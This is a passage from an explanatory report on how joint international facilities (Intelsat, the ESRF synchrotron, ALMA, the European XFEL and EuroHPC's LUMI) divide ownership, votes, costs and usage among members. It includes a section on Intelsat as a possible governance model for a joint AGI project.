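The interim agreement committed its members to negotiate a permanent one, and they met in Washington in February 1969. Most accepted that ownership should follow use in some way, but they disagreed about how to measure use and over what period.

The United States and Britain wanted to measure past use by the charges each member had paid. The Netherlands preferred to combine the previous year's use with guaranteed use over the next two or four years. Satellites take years to plan, and the Dutch delegate argued that members would forecast more carefully if their forecasts were also commitments. But the American delegate expected that members would give low forecasts to avoid having to put up capital, and that the planners would then build too little.

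Either could have been right, depending on the member. A government short of money had a reason to forecast low, while one that could borrow at 6%, earn 14% and gain votes had a reason to forecast high.

Past use was harder to slant, but it favoured countries that had started early. In the *Summary Records of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), Mexico objected that the 13 countries that had used the system would determine the quotas of all 67 members. Australia did not want a member's quota, and hence its bill for capital, to rise simply because traffic had changed elsewhere. It wanted quotas to last three years, partly because many governments would need to approve an increase.

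Members also disagreed about whether domestic traffic should count toward ownership shares. Canada wanted to exclude it, although it expected to use satellites for domestic traffic itself, because large countries would otherwise own too much of a system meant for international calls. Malaysia thought the distinction was unnecessary because a satellite supplies the same power and frequencies for both kinds of traffic.

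Kuwait made the most radical proposal, to divide 40% of the shares equally and only 60% according to use. The table shows what this would have meant for some of the 65 members in its calculation, using forecasts for 1970 that excluded domestic traffic.

| Member | Share by use alone | Share under Kuwait's plan |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.6% | 19.58% |
| United Kingdom | 10.3% | 6.80% |
| Japan | 5.0% | 3.62% |
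| India | 2.4% | 2.06% |
| Kuwait | 0.5% | 0.92% |

Kuwait complained that, with shares based on use, fewer than ten countries would hold more than two-thirds of the total. This was a slight exaggeration, as the ten largest shares in its own table add up to 65.7%. Syria and Nigeria also supported a 40/60 division. Nigeria pointed out that some countries with no traffic could afford to invest, but warned that poorer ones might be unable to take up a large fixed share.

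The plan would have spread votes more widely, but it would also have separated ownership from use. With P at 200 and C at 120, the American net cost would have risen from 37.9 to 47.5, and the United States would have had a strong interest in lower charges. Kuwait's net cost would have fallen from 0.6 to about 0.26, although it would have had to contribute nearly twice as much capital. The members did not adopt the plan.

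### The yearly reset

The permanent rules are in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) and the operating agreement attached to it, both in force from February 1973. They based ownership on past use, including domestic use, and measured that use in money. Every user paid the same rate for the same type of service, so a member's share of the charges roughly matched its share of the traffic.

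On 1 March each year, Intelsat divided the charges each member owed for the previous six months by the number of days they covered. Each member's share of the total of these daily averages became its new investment share. Dividing by days prevented a new user from receiving too small a share. A member that owed $1 million for 100 days counted the same as one that owed $1.8 million for 180 days. Intelsat ignored any use that had lasted less than 90 days.

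With a six-month window, a member that wanted a smaller share could, at least in principle, delay new traffic until March. But it would have to postpone real calls, which is a greater sacrifice than submitting a low forecast.

Every member had to own at least 0.05%, even if it sent no traffic. The agreement initially limited total capital to $500 million, so the smallest members would contribute at most about $250,000 each. A member whose share was about to rise could ask for a smaller increase, but Intelsat granted this only to the extent that other members agreed to take the difference. For example, a member might want 4.5% when its share is due to rise from 4% to 6%. If two others with shares of 20% and 5% are willing to take only one point between them, they get 0.8 and 0.2 points, and the first member ends up with 5%. Members amended the rules on minimum and reduced shares in 1996, as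 Colombia's *Decreto 1472 de 2002* (2002) records.

Intelsat based the price of shares on its accounts. It took the original cost of its assets, deducted depreciation and debts, and adjusted for any return on capital that it had underpaid or overpaid. For example, if the assets had cost 2,000, deducting 800 for depreciation and 200 for debts would value the capital at 1,000. The next table shows a reset at that value.

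| Member | Old share | New share | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 27% | Receives 30 |
| B | 50% | 51% | Pays 10 |
| C | 20% | 22% | Pays 20 |

A's investment falls from 300 to 270, and A receives the other 30 in cash. If the return on capital is 14%, A loses 4.2 a year in future returns. The exchange is fair only if A can earn about 14% on the 30 elsewhere. If it could earn only 8%, it would receive 2.4 a year and be worse off. The agreement therefore required the Board of Governors, which ran Intelsat, to set the return as close as possible to the cost of money on world markets, after an allowance for risk. A member would then have little reason to want more or less than its share.

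In practice the return was generous, with a target of 16% to 18% before tax, according to COMSAT's *Form 10-K Annual Report* (1994). The report also shows that ownership could change gradually, with the American share falling from 21.9% in March 1992 to 21.8% a year later and 20.2% in March 1994. Intelsat's capital was about $1,687 million at the end of 1993, so the last reset, a fall of 1.6 points, would have brought COMSAT roughly $27 million.

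A fixed pricing method spared members an argument like the one NASA and ESA had over the value of cargo and connecting modules. But the price came from the accounts, which don't always reflect what satellites can earn. If the system were worth 1,500, A would receive 30 for a stake worth 45. If it were worth 600, B and C would pay 30 for a stake worth 18. Overpaying became a more serious risk once customers could go elsewhere, because a member that moved its calls to a cable would use Intelsat less and could sell part of its stake to the remaining users at the accounting price.

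### Who held the votes

Votes on the Board of Governors depended on investment shares, but generally only on the part of each share that came from international traffic. A large country's domestic calls could therefore increase its ownership without increasing its votes, which answered half of Canada's objection. The main exceptions were calls between parts of a country separated by sea or by another country's territory, so traffic between Hawaii and the mainland still counted toward votes.

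No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. Any excess was divided equally among the other governors, which favoured the small ones. On a board of 20, a governor entitled to 52% would lose 12 percentage points and each of the others would gain about 0.63, so a governor with 1% would then have about 1.63%. The cap applied only to votes, so the largest member still had to provide capital for its full share.

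The cap alone left the United States with a veto. Important decisions needed the support of at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, and a member with 40% could prevent the rest from reaching two-thirds. But the 1971 agreement also let a decision pass if all but three of the governors supported it, however many votes they held. On a board of 20, any 17 governors could overrule the United States, so it needed three allies to block a decision.

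Whether the cap was 40% or another figure also came to matter less. Kuwait's figures had already put the American share of international traffic at 31.6% for 1970, and by 1994 the United States' ownership share was barely half the cap.

The heavy users ran the organisation through its board, which set the actual charges, approved the budget and awarded the larger contracts. The board was meant to have about 20 governors, mostly from members or groups with large enough shares to qualify for a seat. Five or more small members from the same region could also choose a governor together, whatever their combined share, but there could be no more than five of these regional seats. Every member had an equal vote in two other bodies, which dealt with general policy and broad rules on charges.

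A poor country could thus buy circuits at the same rate as the United States and still have almost no say in what Intelsat built. Its return ratio was close to 1, but because ownership was matched to use, any inequality in use became an inequality in ownership. A country with few telephones used Intelsat little and so had a small share, and a larger share would not have given it more telephones.

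### Uniform prices and the arrival of rivals

Intelsat charged the same for a given type of service on a busy Atlantic route as on a route to a small African country. This pricing was an important benefit for poorer members, and it was easy to maintain while Intelsat had a near-monopoly. Domestic satellite systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s.

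Suppose a busy route and a quiet one each carry 100 circuits. Each circuit costs 6 to provide on the busy route and 14 on the quiet one. Intelsat charges 10 on both, which covers its total cost of 2,000. A cable company then offers circuits on the busy route for 7. If Intelsat keeps its price at 10, it loses the busy route and earns 1,000 on the quiet one, which costs 1,400. If it cuts its price to 7 on both routes, it earns 1,400 against costs of 2,000. It could cover its costs by charging 7 on the busy route and 14 on the quiet one, but the rule on equal rates prevented this.

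Members had some protection against rival satellites. Before a member used a separate system, Intelsat considered whether that system would cause it significant economic harm. But the heavy users increasingly had interests in competing systems. American regulators authorised separate international satellite systems in 1985, and COMSAT's three largest customers, AT&T, MCI and Sprint, were also part-owners of undersea cables. In 1992 Intelsat relaxed the harm test to allow up to 1,250 public telephone circuits on each rival satellite, and it aimed to abolish the test later in the decade.

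Tying ownership to use removed most of the reasons Intelsat's largest users had to argue with other members about charges, but it could not keep them loyal, because each still compared Intelsat's charge with the price of a cable. According to Hadshar, competition pushed prices down in rich countries, and the rule on equal rates extended the cuts to poor countries, where prices would otherwise have been much higher. The end of the Cold War also weakened the American interest in winning over developing countries through satellite links. Rich members no longer supported the arrangement, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. ITSO (2026), the intergovernmental body that remained after privatisation, reports that the company later agreed to a takeover by SES, another satellite operator.

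### Forethought's case for Intelsat as a model for AI

Hadshar's report, published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes early Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Earlier writers had often used the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as models. Hadshar argues that Intelsat, a commercial satellite organisation, is a useful addition because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

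The main evidence is that Intelsat succeeded quickly. Members signed the interim agreement two years after the American law that created COMSAT, and the satellites reached every continent by 1969. The United States could have built the system alone. COMSAT raised $200 million from an oversubscribed share sale and had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed. But the American government wanted a global system that would win it friends in developing countries, and it needed those countries to accept ground stations. The Europeans considered building a rival system, found that they lacked the technology, and settled for a say in the joint one and access to its technical information.

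Hadshar draws two lessons for designing an AI project. The first is to weight votes but require a supermajority for important decisions, so that the United States keeps primary control and its allies retain some influence. The second is to start with a few allies and an interim agreement. In 1964 the United States got control of the early decisions in exchange for a promise to renegotiate later, and all sides expected its technical lead to shrink before the renegotiation.

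That bargain may be harder to repeat. Hadshar accepts that if the United States expects its lead in AI to grow, it will be less willing to give up later influence for a quick agreement. The United States also depends more on its allies than it did in the 1960s, because it needs chips made by TSMC in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from ASML in the Netherlands. This strengthens the allies' bargaining position but may encourage them to hold out for more. Governments were deeply involved in satellites from the start, whereas private companies lead in AI and own nearly all the processors. The potential benefits of AGI are also much larger, which could make even a small share worth having but would leave countries outside the project further behind.

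The most serious difference is probably military. Intelsat's rules excluded specialised military services, and armed forces built separate satellite systems for their secret traffic. Hadshar expects AGI to matter much more for intelligence, cyber operations and weapons, and suggests limiting full access to a small group of close allies, such as the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Other countries could join later with fewer rights.

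Hadshar does not argue that a joint AGI project is desirable, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model for one than CERN or the Manhattan Project. Hadshar also leaves open how such a project should weight votes and share benefits. Intelsat based both on the charges each member paid, which suited telephone calls because a member that made more of them posed little threat to its partners. If a member used a joint AI system to design weapons, its partners would have reason to object even if its charges covered the full cost of the computing.

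## Allocating beam time by merit and correcting national imbalances

Intelsat members chose how much to use and paid accordingly. At the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in Grenoble, scientists compete for beam time, while their governments pay a fixed share of the cost regardless of how much time they win. In the ESRF's first decade, scientists from some countries consistently won more beam time than their governments paid for, and scientists from others won less. The members have since tried to correct this with a reserve of time, a charge for overuse and fixed limits.

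A synchrotron sends electrons around a ring at nearly the speed of light, and magnets make them give off intense X-rays. The ESRF directs these X-rays to about 40 experimental stations, called beamlines, where scientists study anything from proteins and batteries to fossils. It allocates beam time, the time a team has on one beamline, in eight-hour shifts. Figures in NordForsk's *Evaluation of NORDSYNC and Nordic membership of the ESRF* (2012) imply that the facility delivered about 14,600 shifts in 2010 on a budget of €98 million, or roughly €6,700 a shift, including spending on upgrades.

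### How a proposal wins time

ESRF's *Proposal Review* describes the procedure in force in 2026, which has two rounds a year. Each team names the beamline it wants and explains its experiment. The proposal then goes to one of 13 panels of outside experts, each covering a group of similar beamlines. Every reviewer grades the proposal from 0 to 5.5. The panel then meets to agree on final grades and rank the proposals, while ESRF staff check that each experiment is safe and technically possible. Teams hear the result 10 to 12 weeks after the deadline. A Danish government page on the facility, *ESRF*, reports more than 2,000 applications a year and a success rate of about 50%.

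Biologists who study protein structures need many short visits, so the ESRF also lets groups of laboratories apply for a block of time and decide for themselves which samples to measure. When NordForsk described the system, the committee for that field awarded about 80% of its time to these groups and chose them mainly on their previous use and performance.

A country can also pay for time outside the competition. *Impact evaluation of ESRF* (Brown, Seth and colleagues, 2023), a study for the British research council that pays the UK's subscription, reports that thirteen beamlines belong to partner groups that built them and pay to run them. The partners can give priority to their own members but must leave a third of the time for open review. Britain spends about €1.7 million a year on one such beamline, and Norway has shared a pair with Switzerland since 1995.

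### Why merit leaves some members short

Because the panels ignore who pays, a country's share of beam time will match its share of the funding only if it also submits that share of the good proposals. From the start, Germany and Italy received less time than they paid for, while Britain, Spain and the Nordic countries received more.

Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden belong to the ESRF through a consortium, Nordsync, which originally paid 4% of the costs. Between 2005 and 2010 its scientists used between 5.2% and 6.4% of the beam time each year, an average return ratio (share of time divided by share of costs) of about 1.46.

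The Nordic countries had a high return ratio partly because they paid little. France and Germany had set a minimum contribution of 4% for full membership, and the four countries formed a consortium to reach it together because they wanted to pay less than their usual GDP-based share. A member that negotiates a low contribution will have a high return ratio even if its scientists are only average.

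The Nordic groups were probably better than average. NordForsk found that they were concentrated in a few fields, where they won about twice the usual share of time. Denmark and Norway gave their scientists separate grants for research at the facility, and the Danish grant was worth about DKK 7 million a year. Nordic scientists had also helped to design several beamlines, and Swedish biologists held five of the blocks for protein work.

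Germany's and Italy's low use is harder to explain. Both had synchrotrons at home, which may have reduced their demand for beam time at Grenoble, but Britain also had its own, and British scientists won more than their share.

Members also track the contracts that the ESRF awards to their companies. The ESRF's bylaws allow any member to ask for corrective measures if contracts are badly out of line with contributions. In the early years, Italian firms received only 0.6 to 0.7 of a proportional share, so Italy was behind on both beam time and contracts. Spain was ahead on beam time, but its firms received only 0.3 of a proportional share of contracts. Nordic firms were at about 0.6 by 2008, when Nordic scientists were using well over their share of beam time. A government could therefore conclude from beam time alone that it is doing well, while its industry ministry concludes from contracts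 that it is doing badly.

### The 80/20 rule

In 2004 the ESRF's Council, where the members' governments decide policy, adopted a correction for national imbalances. The facility would continue to allocate 80% of beam time on merit alone. For the remaining 20%, it would combine the committees' grades with an algorithm that favoured proposals from countries using less than their share. Members call the aim scientific *juste retour*, or fair return.

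The voting rules help explain why the countries that were ahead could not prevent this. A change in how members share beam time needs support from members holding two-thirds of the capital, and no more than half of the members can vote against it. Britain, Spain and Nordsync together held 22% of the capital and three of the eight votes, which was not enough to block the change under either condition. Germany and Italy, which together held 40.5% of the capital, could have blocked any rule they disliked.

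The ESRF considered that the new rule caused no significant loss of scientific quality, because peer review is too imprecise to separate proposals with similar grades. Suppose a beamline has room for two more experiments, and the next four proposals have grades of 3.9 (Swedish), 3.8 (Danish), 3.7 (German) and 3.6 (Italian). Taking the German and Italian proposals instead of the Nordic ones lowers the average grade by 0.2, which may be less than the difference between two reviewers reading the same proposal. The argument is plausible as long as the algorithm chooses among proposals close to the cut-off. It is weaker if an underusing country has few good proposals and the facility must accept some from far below the cut-off. The ESRF was also judging its own rule, and its management had reason to want the dispute settled.

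### When a 20% reserve is large enough

Let *c* be a member's contribution share and *m* the share of time it would win on merit. From the 80% of time that merit decides, the member gets 0.8*m*. To finish with a return ratio of exactly 1, it needs this much from the reserve:

c − 0.8m

The reserve can give a member time but cannot take away what it has already won. The amount must therefore be zero or more, which means that:

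m ≤ c / 0.8 = 1.25c

A 20% reserve can fully restore the balance only if no member's share of the time awarded on merit is more than 1.25 times its contribution share. If every member meets this condition, the extra time they need adds up to exactly 20% of the total, because contribution shares and merit shares each add up to 100%. If one member exceeds the limit, at least one other member will receive less than its contribution share.

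The table shows how the rule works for members A, B and C, who pay 60%, 30% and 10%. In the first case, B wins 1.2 times its contribution share on merit. In the second, it wins 1.5 times its share, and the facility divides the reserve between A and C in proportion to their shortfalls.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B wins 36% on merit** | | | |
| Share won on merit | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Time from the 80% | 44 | 28.8 | 7.2 |
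| Time from the reserve | 16 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Final use share | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| **B wins 45% on merit** | | | |
| Share won on merit | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Time from the 80% | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Time from the reserve | 15.4 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Final use share | 55.4% | 36% | 8.6% |

In the second case, A and C together need 26 points, but the reserve has only 20. A's return ratio improves from 0.83 to 0.92 and C's from 0.5 to 0.86. B gets none of the reserve and keeps its ratio of 1.2.

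Nordsync was in B's position. A consortium that pays 4% and wins 6% on merit has a ratio of 1.5, and it gets 4.8% from the merit-based time alone, more than the 4% it pays for. In general, if merit decides all but a fraction *r* of the time, the reserve can correct ratios only up to 1/(1 − *r*). A reserve of 10% could correct ratios only up to 1.11, and correcting a ratio of 1.5 would take a reserve of one-third.

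The actual reserve was also less strict than the calculation assumes. In 2010 Nordic scientists used 6.4% of the time. Without any reserve time, they would have needed 8% of the merit-based time to reach that figure. They more likely received some reserve time as well, because the algorithm gave other countries preference without excluding anyone. Hours on different beamlines are also not interchangeable. An Italian chemist cannot use a free shift on a beamline built for medical imaging, so a reserve can be large enough in total but still have too few hours on the beamlines that underusing countries need.

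### Charging for overuse

Because the reserve could not remove every imbalance, the members also agreed to charge for "substantial overuse", which they defined as use more than one-eighth above the contribution share. For Nordsync, the threshold is 4.5%. (NordForsk prints the margin as 0.125%, but the 4.5% figure shows that it means 12.5% of the share.) Nordsync has paid the charge since 2005.

The margin of one-eighth of a member's share is meant to allow for normal variation, but it is very narrow for small members. Nordsync's margin was half a percentage point, and its use fell by 1.1 points between 2005 and 2006. France, with a 27.5% share, had a margin of 3.4 points. A small member that wins exactly its share on average could still exceed the threshold in a good year.

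Nordsync's regular contribution for 2011 was €3,472,800. The ESRF added €541,100 for overuse in 2009, which raised the bill by 16% to €4,013,900. Nordic scientists used 950 shifts in 2009, or 5.9% of the total, about 306 more than a 4% share would have given them. The charge was therefore about €1,800 per additional shift, or about €2,400 per shift if it covered only use above 4.5%. Both figures are less than half the roughly €5,400 that Nordsync's regular contribution came to for each shift in the 4% share. Counting the charge as part of Nordsync's contribution lowers its return ratio from about 1.48 to 1.28.

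A low charge may be justified, since Nordic scientists had won the time with better proposals and a full price might have led their governments to refuse. But the money went into the ESRF's budget, and the German and Italian scientists who had lost out did not get any shifts back. The charge also fell on research councils, which pay two years later and can do little about it, because scientists decide whether to apply and panels decide who succeeds.

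Spain chose not to pay, so the ESRF limited its use to 4%. Members that won more than their share of beam time could buy the excess or give it up. Buying it keeps the best experiments, at least from countries that can afford them. Giving it up costs a finance ministry nothing, but some Spanish proposals will be rejected while weaker ones from other countries are accepted.

### Fixed limits for Britain and Italy

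The convention required Britain to pay 14% and Italy 15%, but in 2010 both had to reduce their contributions for 2011–2013. The Council responded by limiting Britain to 10.32% of the beam time and Italy to 13.41% for those three years.

The two limits probably had very different effects. Italian scientists had tended to use less beam time than Italy paid for, so a limit a little below 15% may have excluded few or none of their experiments. British scientists had been winning more than 14%, so a limit of 10.32% would have cut their beam time by over a quarter.

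That time had to go to someone. If panels gave part of it to Nordic scientists, Nordsync's use would rise and so would its bill for overuse, even though it had not asked for more time. Its delegation therefore warned that it would not automatically pay for use above 6%.

Scientists also disliked the limits because teams at the ESRF often include several nationalities. Interviewees told NordForsk that colleagues from restricted countries would become less attractive partners, however good they were. A Swiss group choosing between a British and a Dutch laboratory would have reason to prefer the Dutch one. The same interviewees thought it fair to favour countries with low use. Their views are useful evidence of what scientists will accept, but 22 of the 26 interviewees were Nordic or worked for Nordic institutions, and merit review had served them well. German and Italian scientists might have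 been less satisfied with the old system.

The lower contributions became permanent even though the limits were temporary. By December 2024, according to Mitchell (2024), the ESRF's head of business development, Britain's share was 10.5% and Italy's was 13.2%. Germany's had fallen from 25.5% to 24%. Russia, which had joined with 6%, and Nordsync, which had risen from 4% to 5%, made up the difference.

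British use of the ESRF fell along with Britain's contribution. Brown and colleagues found that Britain accounted for about 9% of visits and 10% of individual users between 2011 and 2018. They also credit British scientists with 17% of publications linked to the ESRF, but this figure cannot be compared directly with Britain's share of use or funding, because most of these papers have authors from several countries and count once for each country. National shares calculated this way add up to far more than 100%, so most members can report a larger share of publications than of funding.

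### How the Nordic countries divide their bill

Nordsync's members had the same problem among themselves. Their original agreement fixed each country's part of the 4%, whatever its scientists used. In 2007 they replaced the fixed shares with a formula based on past use, much as Intelsat had done with ownership in the 1970s. For each experiment, they multiply three numbers:

weighted shifts = shifts used × national fraction × weight

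The national fraction is the number of participating institutions from one country divided by the number from all countries that belong to the ESRF. The weight is 1 for an ordinary proposal, 0.25 for one on a partner-run beamline and 0 for industrial work. Proposals on a partner-run beamline presumably count for less because the partners have already paid for the beamline.

Two invented proposals illustrate the calculation. The first is an ordinary experiment that uses 18 shifts and involves two Swedish institutions, one Danish and one French. Sweden's fraction is 2/4 and Denmark's is 1/4, so Sweden gets 18 × 0.5 × 1 = 9 weighted shifts and Denmark gets 4.5. The second uses 24 shifts on a partner-run beamline and involves two Norwegian institutions, one Swiss and one American. The American institution does not count, so Norway's fraction is 2/3 and it gets 24 × 2/3 × 0.25 = 4 weighted shifts.

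The Nordic total is 17.5 weighted shifts. If these were the only experiments, Sweden would pay 51.4% of the consortium's bill, Denmark 25.7%, Norway 22.9% and Finland nothing. Without the weights, Norway would have 16 of the 29.5 shifts and pay 54.2%.

The next table shows how the actual shares changed. The last column compares each country's part of the regular contribution for 2011 with what it would have paid under the original agreement.

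| Country | Until 2007 | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | Difference in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 28.5% | 19.9% | 21.9% | −€229,000 |
| Finland | 16.0% | 15.9% | 13.7% | −€80,000 |
| Norway | 14.0% | 25.6% | 18.6% | +€160,000 |
| Sweden | 41.5% | 38.6% | 45.9% | +€153,000 |

Denmark had been paying for its neighbours' experiments for years, and Norway's share rose by more than four-fifths as soon as the formula applied. Norway's share then fell by seven points at the next reset, worth about €243,000 a year. Countries with a few dozen active users will always see swings like this, because one productive group can change the national total. The members soften the swings by averaging three years of use and keeping the new shares for three years. This makes bills lag behind use, so use in 2004 still affected bills in 2010.

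National fractions also depend on counting institutions rather than scientists. If three scientists from one Swedish laboratory work with one Dane, each country has a national fraction of 1/2. The ESRF's own statistics count the individual scientists named in a proposal, which would give Sweden 3/4. Counting institutions also lets a country lower its bill by adding partners from outside the Nordic region. If two German institutions joined the Swedish-Danish-French experiment, Sweden's fraction would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 even if the Germans did very little. No single experiment changes a national bill by much, so scientists probably don't choose partners for this reason.

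The Danish page describes a revised agreement, in force since 2020, under which the countries still adjust their shares every three years according to beam time and any overuse.

### The ESRF's rules in 2025–26

The 80/20 split, the threshold of one-eighth and the limits of 2010 are best treated as history. The ESRF's current rules still list country balance as a criterion alongside merit, to give the funding partners a "fair scientific return". They contain no percentages, so an applicant can't tell from them how good a German proposal must be to displace a Swedish one.

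Each June, the ESRF gives national delegations a list of the previous year's proposals for non-commercial research. The list includes the applicants' names and institutions and the shifts they requested, received and used. A delegation can therefore see whether its country's scientists failed to apply or applied and were turned down. Delegations must keep the information from anyone who might use it against the applicants' interests.

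Some members whose share of use exceeded their share of contributions have raised their contributions instead of paying an annual charge. Austria, an associate member, went from 1.3% to 1.75% in 2018, which the ESRF (2018) attributed to greater use by Austrian scientists. Nordsync's increase from 4% to 5% similarly lowers its return ratio from 1.48 to 1.18, given a use share of 5.9%.

A country's use can fall, however, and a higher contribution is harder to reverse than a charge. The ESRF closed for an upgrade from 2018 to 2020, and many Swedish groups took their work elsewhere. Beye, Cappel and colleagues (2025), in *Swedish Needs in X-ray Science 2025*, report that many never came back. Swedish contributions to publications from the facility fell from 121 in 2020 to 75 in 2023. Sweden once used far more than its share, but in 2024 it used 2.2% of the ESRF. If it still paid 45.9% of Nordsync's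 bill, its contribution would be about 2.3%, so the two may now be close to balance.

The ESRF will also have less beam time to divide. In December 2025 it announced that it would cut its annual running costs by €5 million. According to its *Important Update* (2025), two beamlines will close to public users, two more will lose half their time, and the whole facility will shut for seven consecutive days a year. Contribution shares stay the same, but a country whose scientists depend on one of those four beamlines will lose more than its share of the cut, and a correction based only on national totals will take a year or more to reflect that loss.

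### CERN, ALMA and the European XFEL

CERN divides its costs according to the size of each member's economy and has no national quotas for research. It can do without quotas largely because thousands of scientists from dozens of countries take part in the same few experiments at its main accelerator and analyse the same collisions, so one country's participation rarely uses up time that another needs. A country with many physicists still gets more out of CERN than one with few, but the difference can't be counted in shifts. It can be at the ESRF, where hundreds of small teams take turns and each shift can be attributed to a country.

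ALMA, a radio telescope in the Chilean desert, by contrast divides its observing time into fixed shares. Europe, North America and East Asia, which paid for it, each have a share, and Chile, the host, has 10%. The Joint ALMA Observatory's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026) show the effect on the main group of antennas for the observing year that astronomers applied for in spring 2026.

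| Region | Hours offered | Share of hours | Hours requested | Requested per hour offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 430 | 10% | 2,233 | 5.2 |
| East Asia | 968 | 22.5% | 7,799 | 8.1 |
| Europe | 1,451 | 33.7% | 14,753 | 10.2 |
| North America | 1,451 | 33.7% | 11,165 | 7.7 |

Within these limits, the observatory allocates time by merit. Corvillón (2026) explains in *ALMA Proposal Review* that most teams that apply must supply a reviewer, who ranks ten competing proposals from strongest to weakest. The observatory combines the rankings into one list and fills the schedule from the top, taking account of how much time each region has.

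Each region gets the share it is entitled to, so there is nothing to correct afterwards, but individual astronomers face unequal competition. Europeans request ten hours for every hour available to them, while Chileans request about five. Dividing the hours among the four regions in proportion to their requests would give Europe 41% and Chile 6%. Requests don't measure quality, but some European proposals quite likely fail even though they rank above successful Chilean ones.

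Fixed shares also give teams a reason to apply from the region with the best odds. A team with members in both Munich and Santiago would have better odds if the member in Santiago submitted the proposal. ALMA (2026) therefore requires astronomers with posts in several regions to apply from the one where they spend most of their time, and forbids teams from submitting the same proposal from two regions. It can penalize the projects of anyone who deliberately gives a false affiliation. Chile has additional rules about who qualifies for its hours.

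The European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, can run at most three experiments at once, so beam time is even scarcer than at a synchrotron. It corrects national imbalances by adjusting what members pay rather than how beam time is allocated. It recently changed how members share its operating costs so that payments match use more closely. Swedish scientists used 5.5% of the facility in 2024, and Sweden's fee rose sharply.

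This brings each member's return ratio closer to 1 without turning down a good proposal, but a member pays more when its scientists succeed. Beye and colleagues see no way for Sweden to limit this cost except by limiting its scientists' access. They expect that such limits would lead teams to leave Swedes out, or Swedish scientists to name a foreign colleague as leader of their own project. NordForsk's interviewees had feared much the same from the ESRF's limits 14 years earlier. Beye and colleagues wrote on behalf of Sweden's X-ray users, who naturally want more access, but any rule that penalizes applicants for their nationality gives teams a reason to conceal it.

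### Access for scientists from non-members

Members also have to decide how much time to give countries that pay nothing. The ESRF is fairly strict. Under ESRF's *Users from Non-Contracting Party Countries*, scientists from outside can join a team from a member country, or apply alone if their proposal offers exceptional quality or exceptional technical benefits to synchrotron science. Those who apply alone and succeed receive time from a small quota that the management controls, so no member loses hours from its share. According to an older ESRF presentation, public research is free for everyone, but only users from member states have their travel paid.

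Any registered astronomer may apply to use ALMA. In 2026, applicants from outside the partner regions requested 1,523 hours, about 4% of all hours requested. All the regions give up some of their time for the successful applicants, which avoids concern that one region is giving more than the others.

National synchrotrons go much further in opening their machines to foreign scientists. Swedish scientists used only 41% of MAX IV, the Swedish source in Lund, in 2023, although Sweden pays for most of it. Beye and colleagues describe this as part of a tacit deal in which countries give each other's scientists access to their national machines. More than half of the Swedish publications in the field over the past ten years involved facilities that Sweden's council for research infrastructure does not fund. Nobody calculates a return ratio for these exchanges, and the arrangement works as long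 as each country believes that the others will continue to give access. Britain's Diamond synchrotron will test this when it closes for an upgrade from December 2027 to January 2030. MAX IV's managers say they welcome the additional users, but Beye and colleagues already warn that Swedish scientists should not lose a significant part of their time to them.

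## Dividing computing time by contribution: EuroHPC and the AI gigafactories

A supercomputer can run hundreds of jobs at once, so its owners can divide its use much more finely than that of an X-ray laser that runs three experiments. This has allowed EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, to divide time on its Finnish machine, LUMI, by two rules. Half the time goes to the countries that helped pay for the machine, in proportion to what they paid, and expert reviewers award the other half. EuroHPC is now planning much larger facilities called AI gigafactories, where each public funder's share of time will depend only on how much it contributes.

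### What an hour of computing is worth

The usual unit of computing time is the GPU-hour, one AI processor (GPU) used for one hour. A member with 1,000 GPU-hours can run one processor for 1,000 hours or 1,000 processors for one hour. A new processor can do several times the work of one from a few years earlier, so members need a way to convert hours on one model into hours on another. The common reference is Nvidia's H100. A machine's capacity in H100-equivalents is the number of processors multiplied by the performance of each relative to an H100.

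EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) for the gigafactories include a list of scores. The last column below shows how they affect a member owed 1,000 hours on an H100.

| Processor | Score | Hours that do the same work |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.32 | 431 |
| Nvidia B200 | 3.20 | 313 |
| Google TPU v7 | 3.34 | 299 |
| AMD MI455X | 6.80 | 147 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 7.27 | 138 |

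The scores come from manufacturers' specifications. For each level of numerical precision, the method combines the speed of calculation, C, with a second speed, M, which depends on how fast memory can supply data:

P = 1 / (1/M + 1/C)

The slower of the two limits the result. If M and C are both 4, P is 2, and doubling C raises P only to 2.67.

A single score cannot be accurate for every user. LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI, will have ten times LUMI's capacity for AI but not quite twice its capacity for conventional scientific computing, according to *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond* (Helenius, 2026). An hour on LUMI-AI would therefore be worth about five times as many LUMI hours to a member that trains models as to one that simulates the climate. EuroHPC concedes that any standard measure involves compromises, but it requires bidders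 to accept its method and give up the right to contest it.

Members also need to agree on when each of them can use its hours. Suppose the market price of an hour on a given processor falls by 30% a year as better processors arrive. An hour three years from now is then worth about 0.34 (0.7³) of an hour today, so a member that uses its whole entitlement in the first year gets almost three times the value of one that uses the same number of hours in the fourth. It also gets its results sooner, which may be worth more than the price difference. The decline isn't certain, because a shortage of processors can push prices up for a while. Members can avoid most of the problem by defining an entitlement as a percentage of each year's capacity instead of a total number of hours.

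### LUMI: a guaranteed half and a competitive half

LUMI's *Resource allocation* describes how ten countries, including Finland, Sweden, Norway and Switzerland, share the supercomputer with EuroHPC. EuroHPC allocates its half of the computing time by peer review and sets aside up to 20% of it for companies. Each country receives a part of the other half according to its contribution and allocates that part under its own policy, as if LUMI were an extension of its national computers. Equally good proposals can therefore succeed in one country and fail in another.

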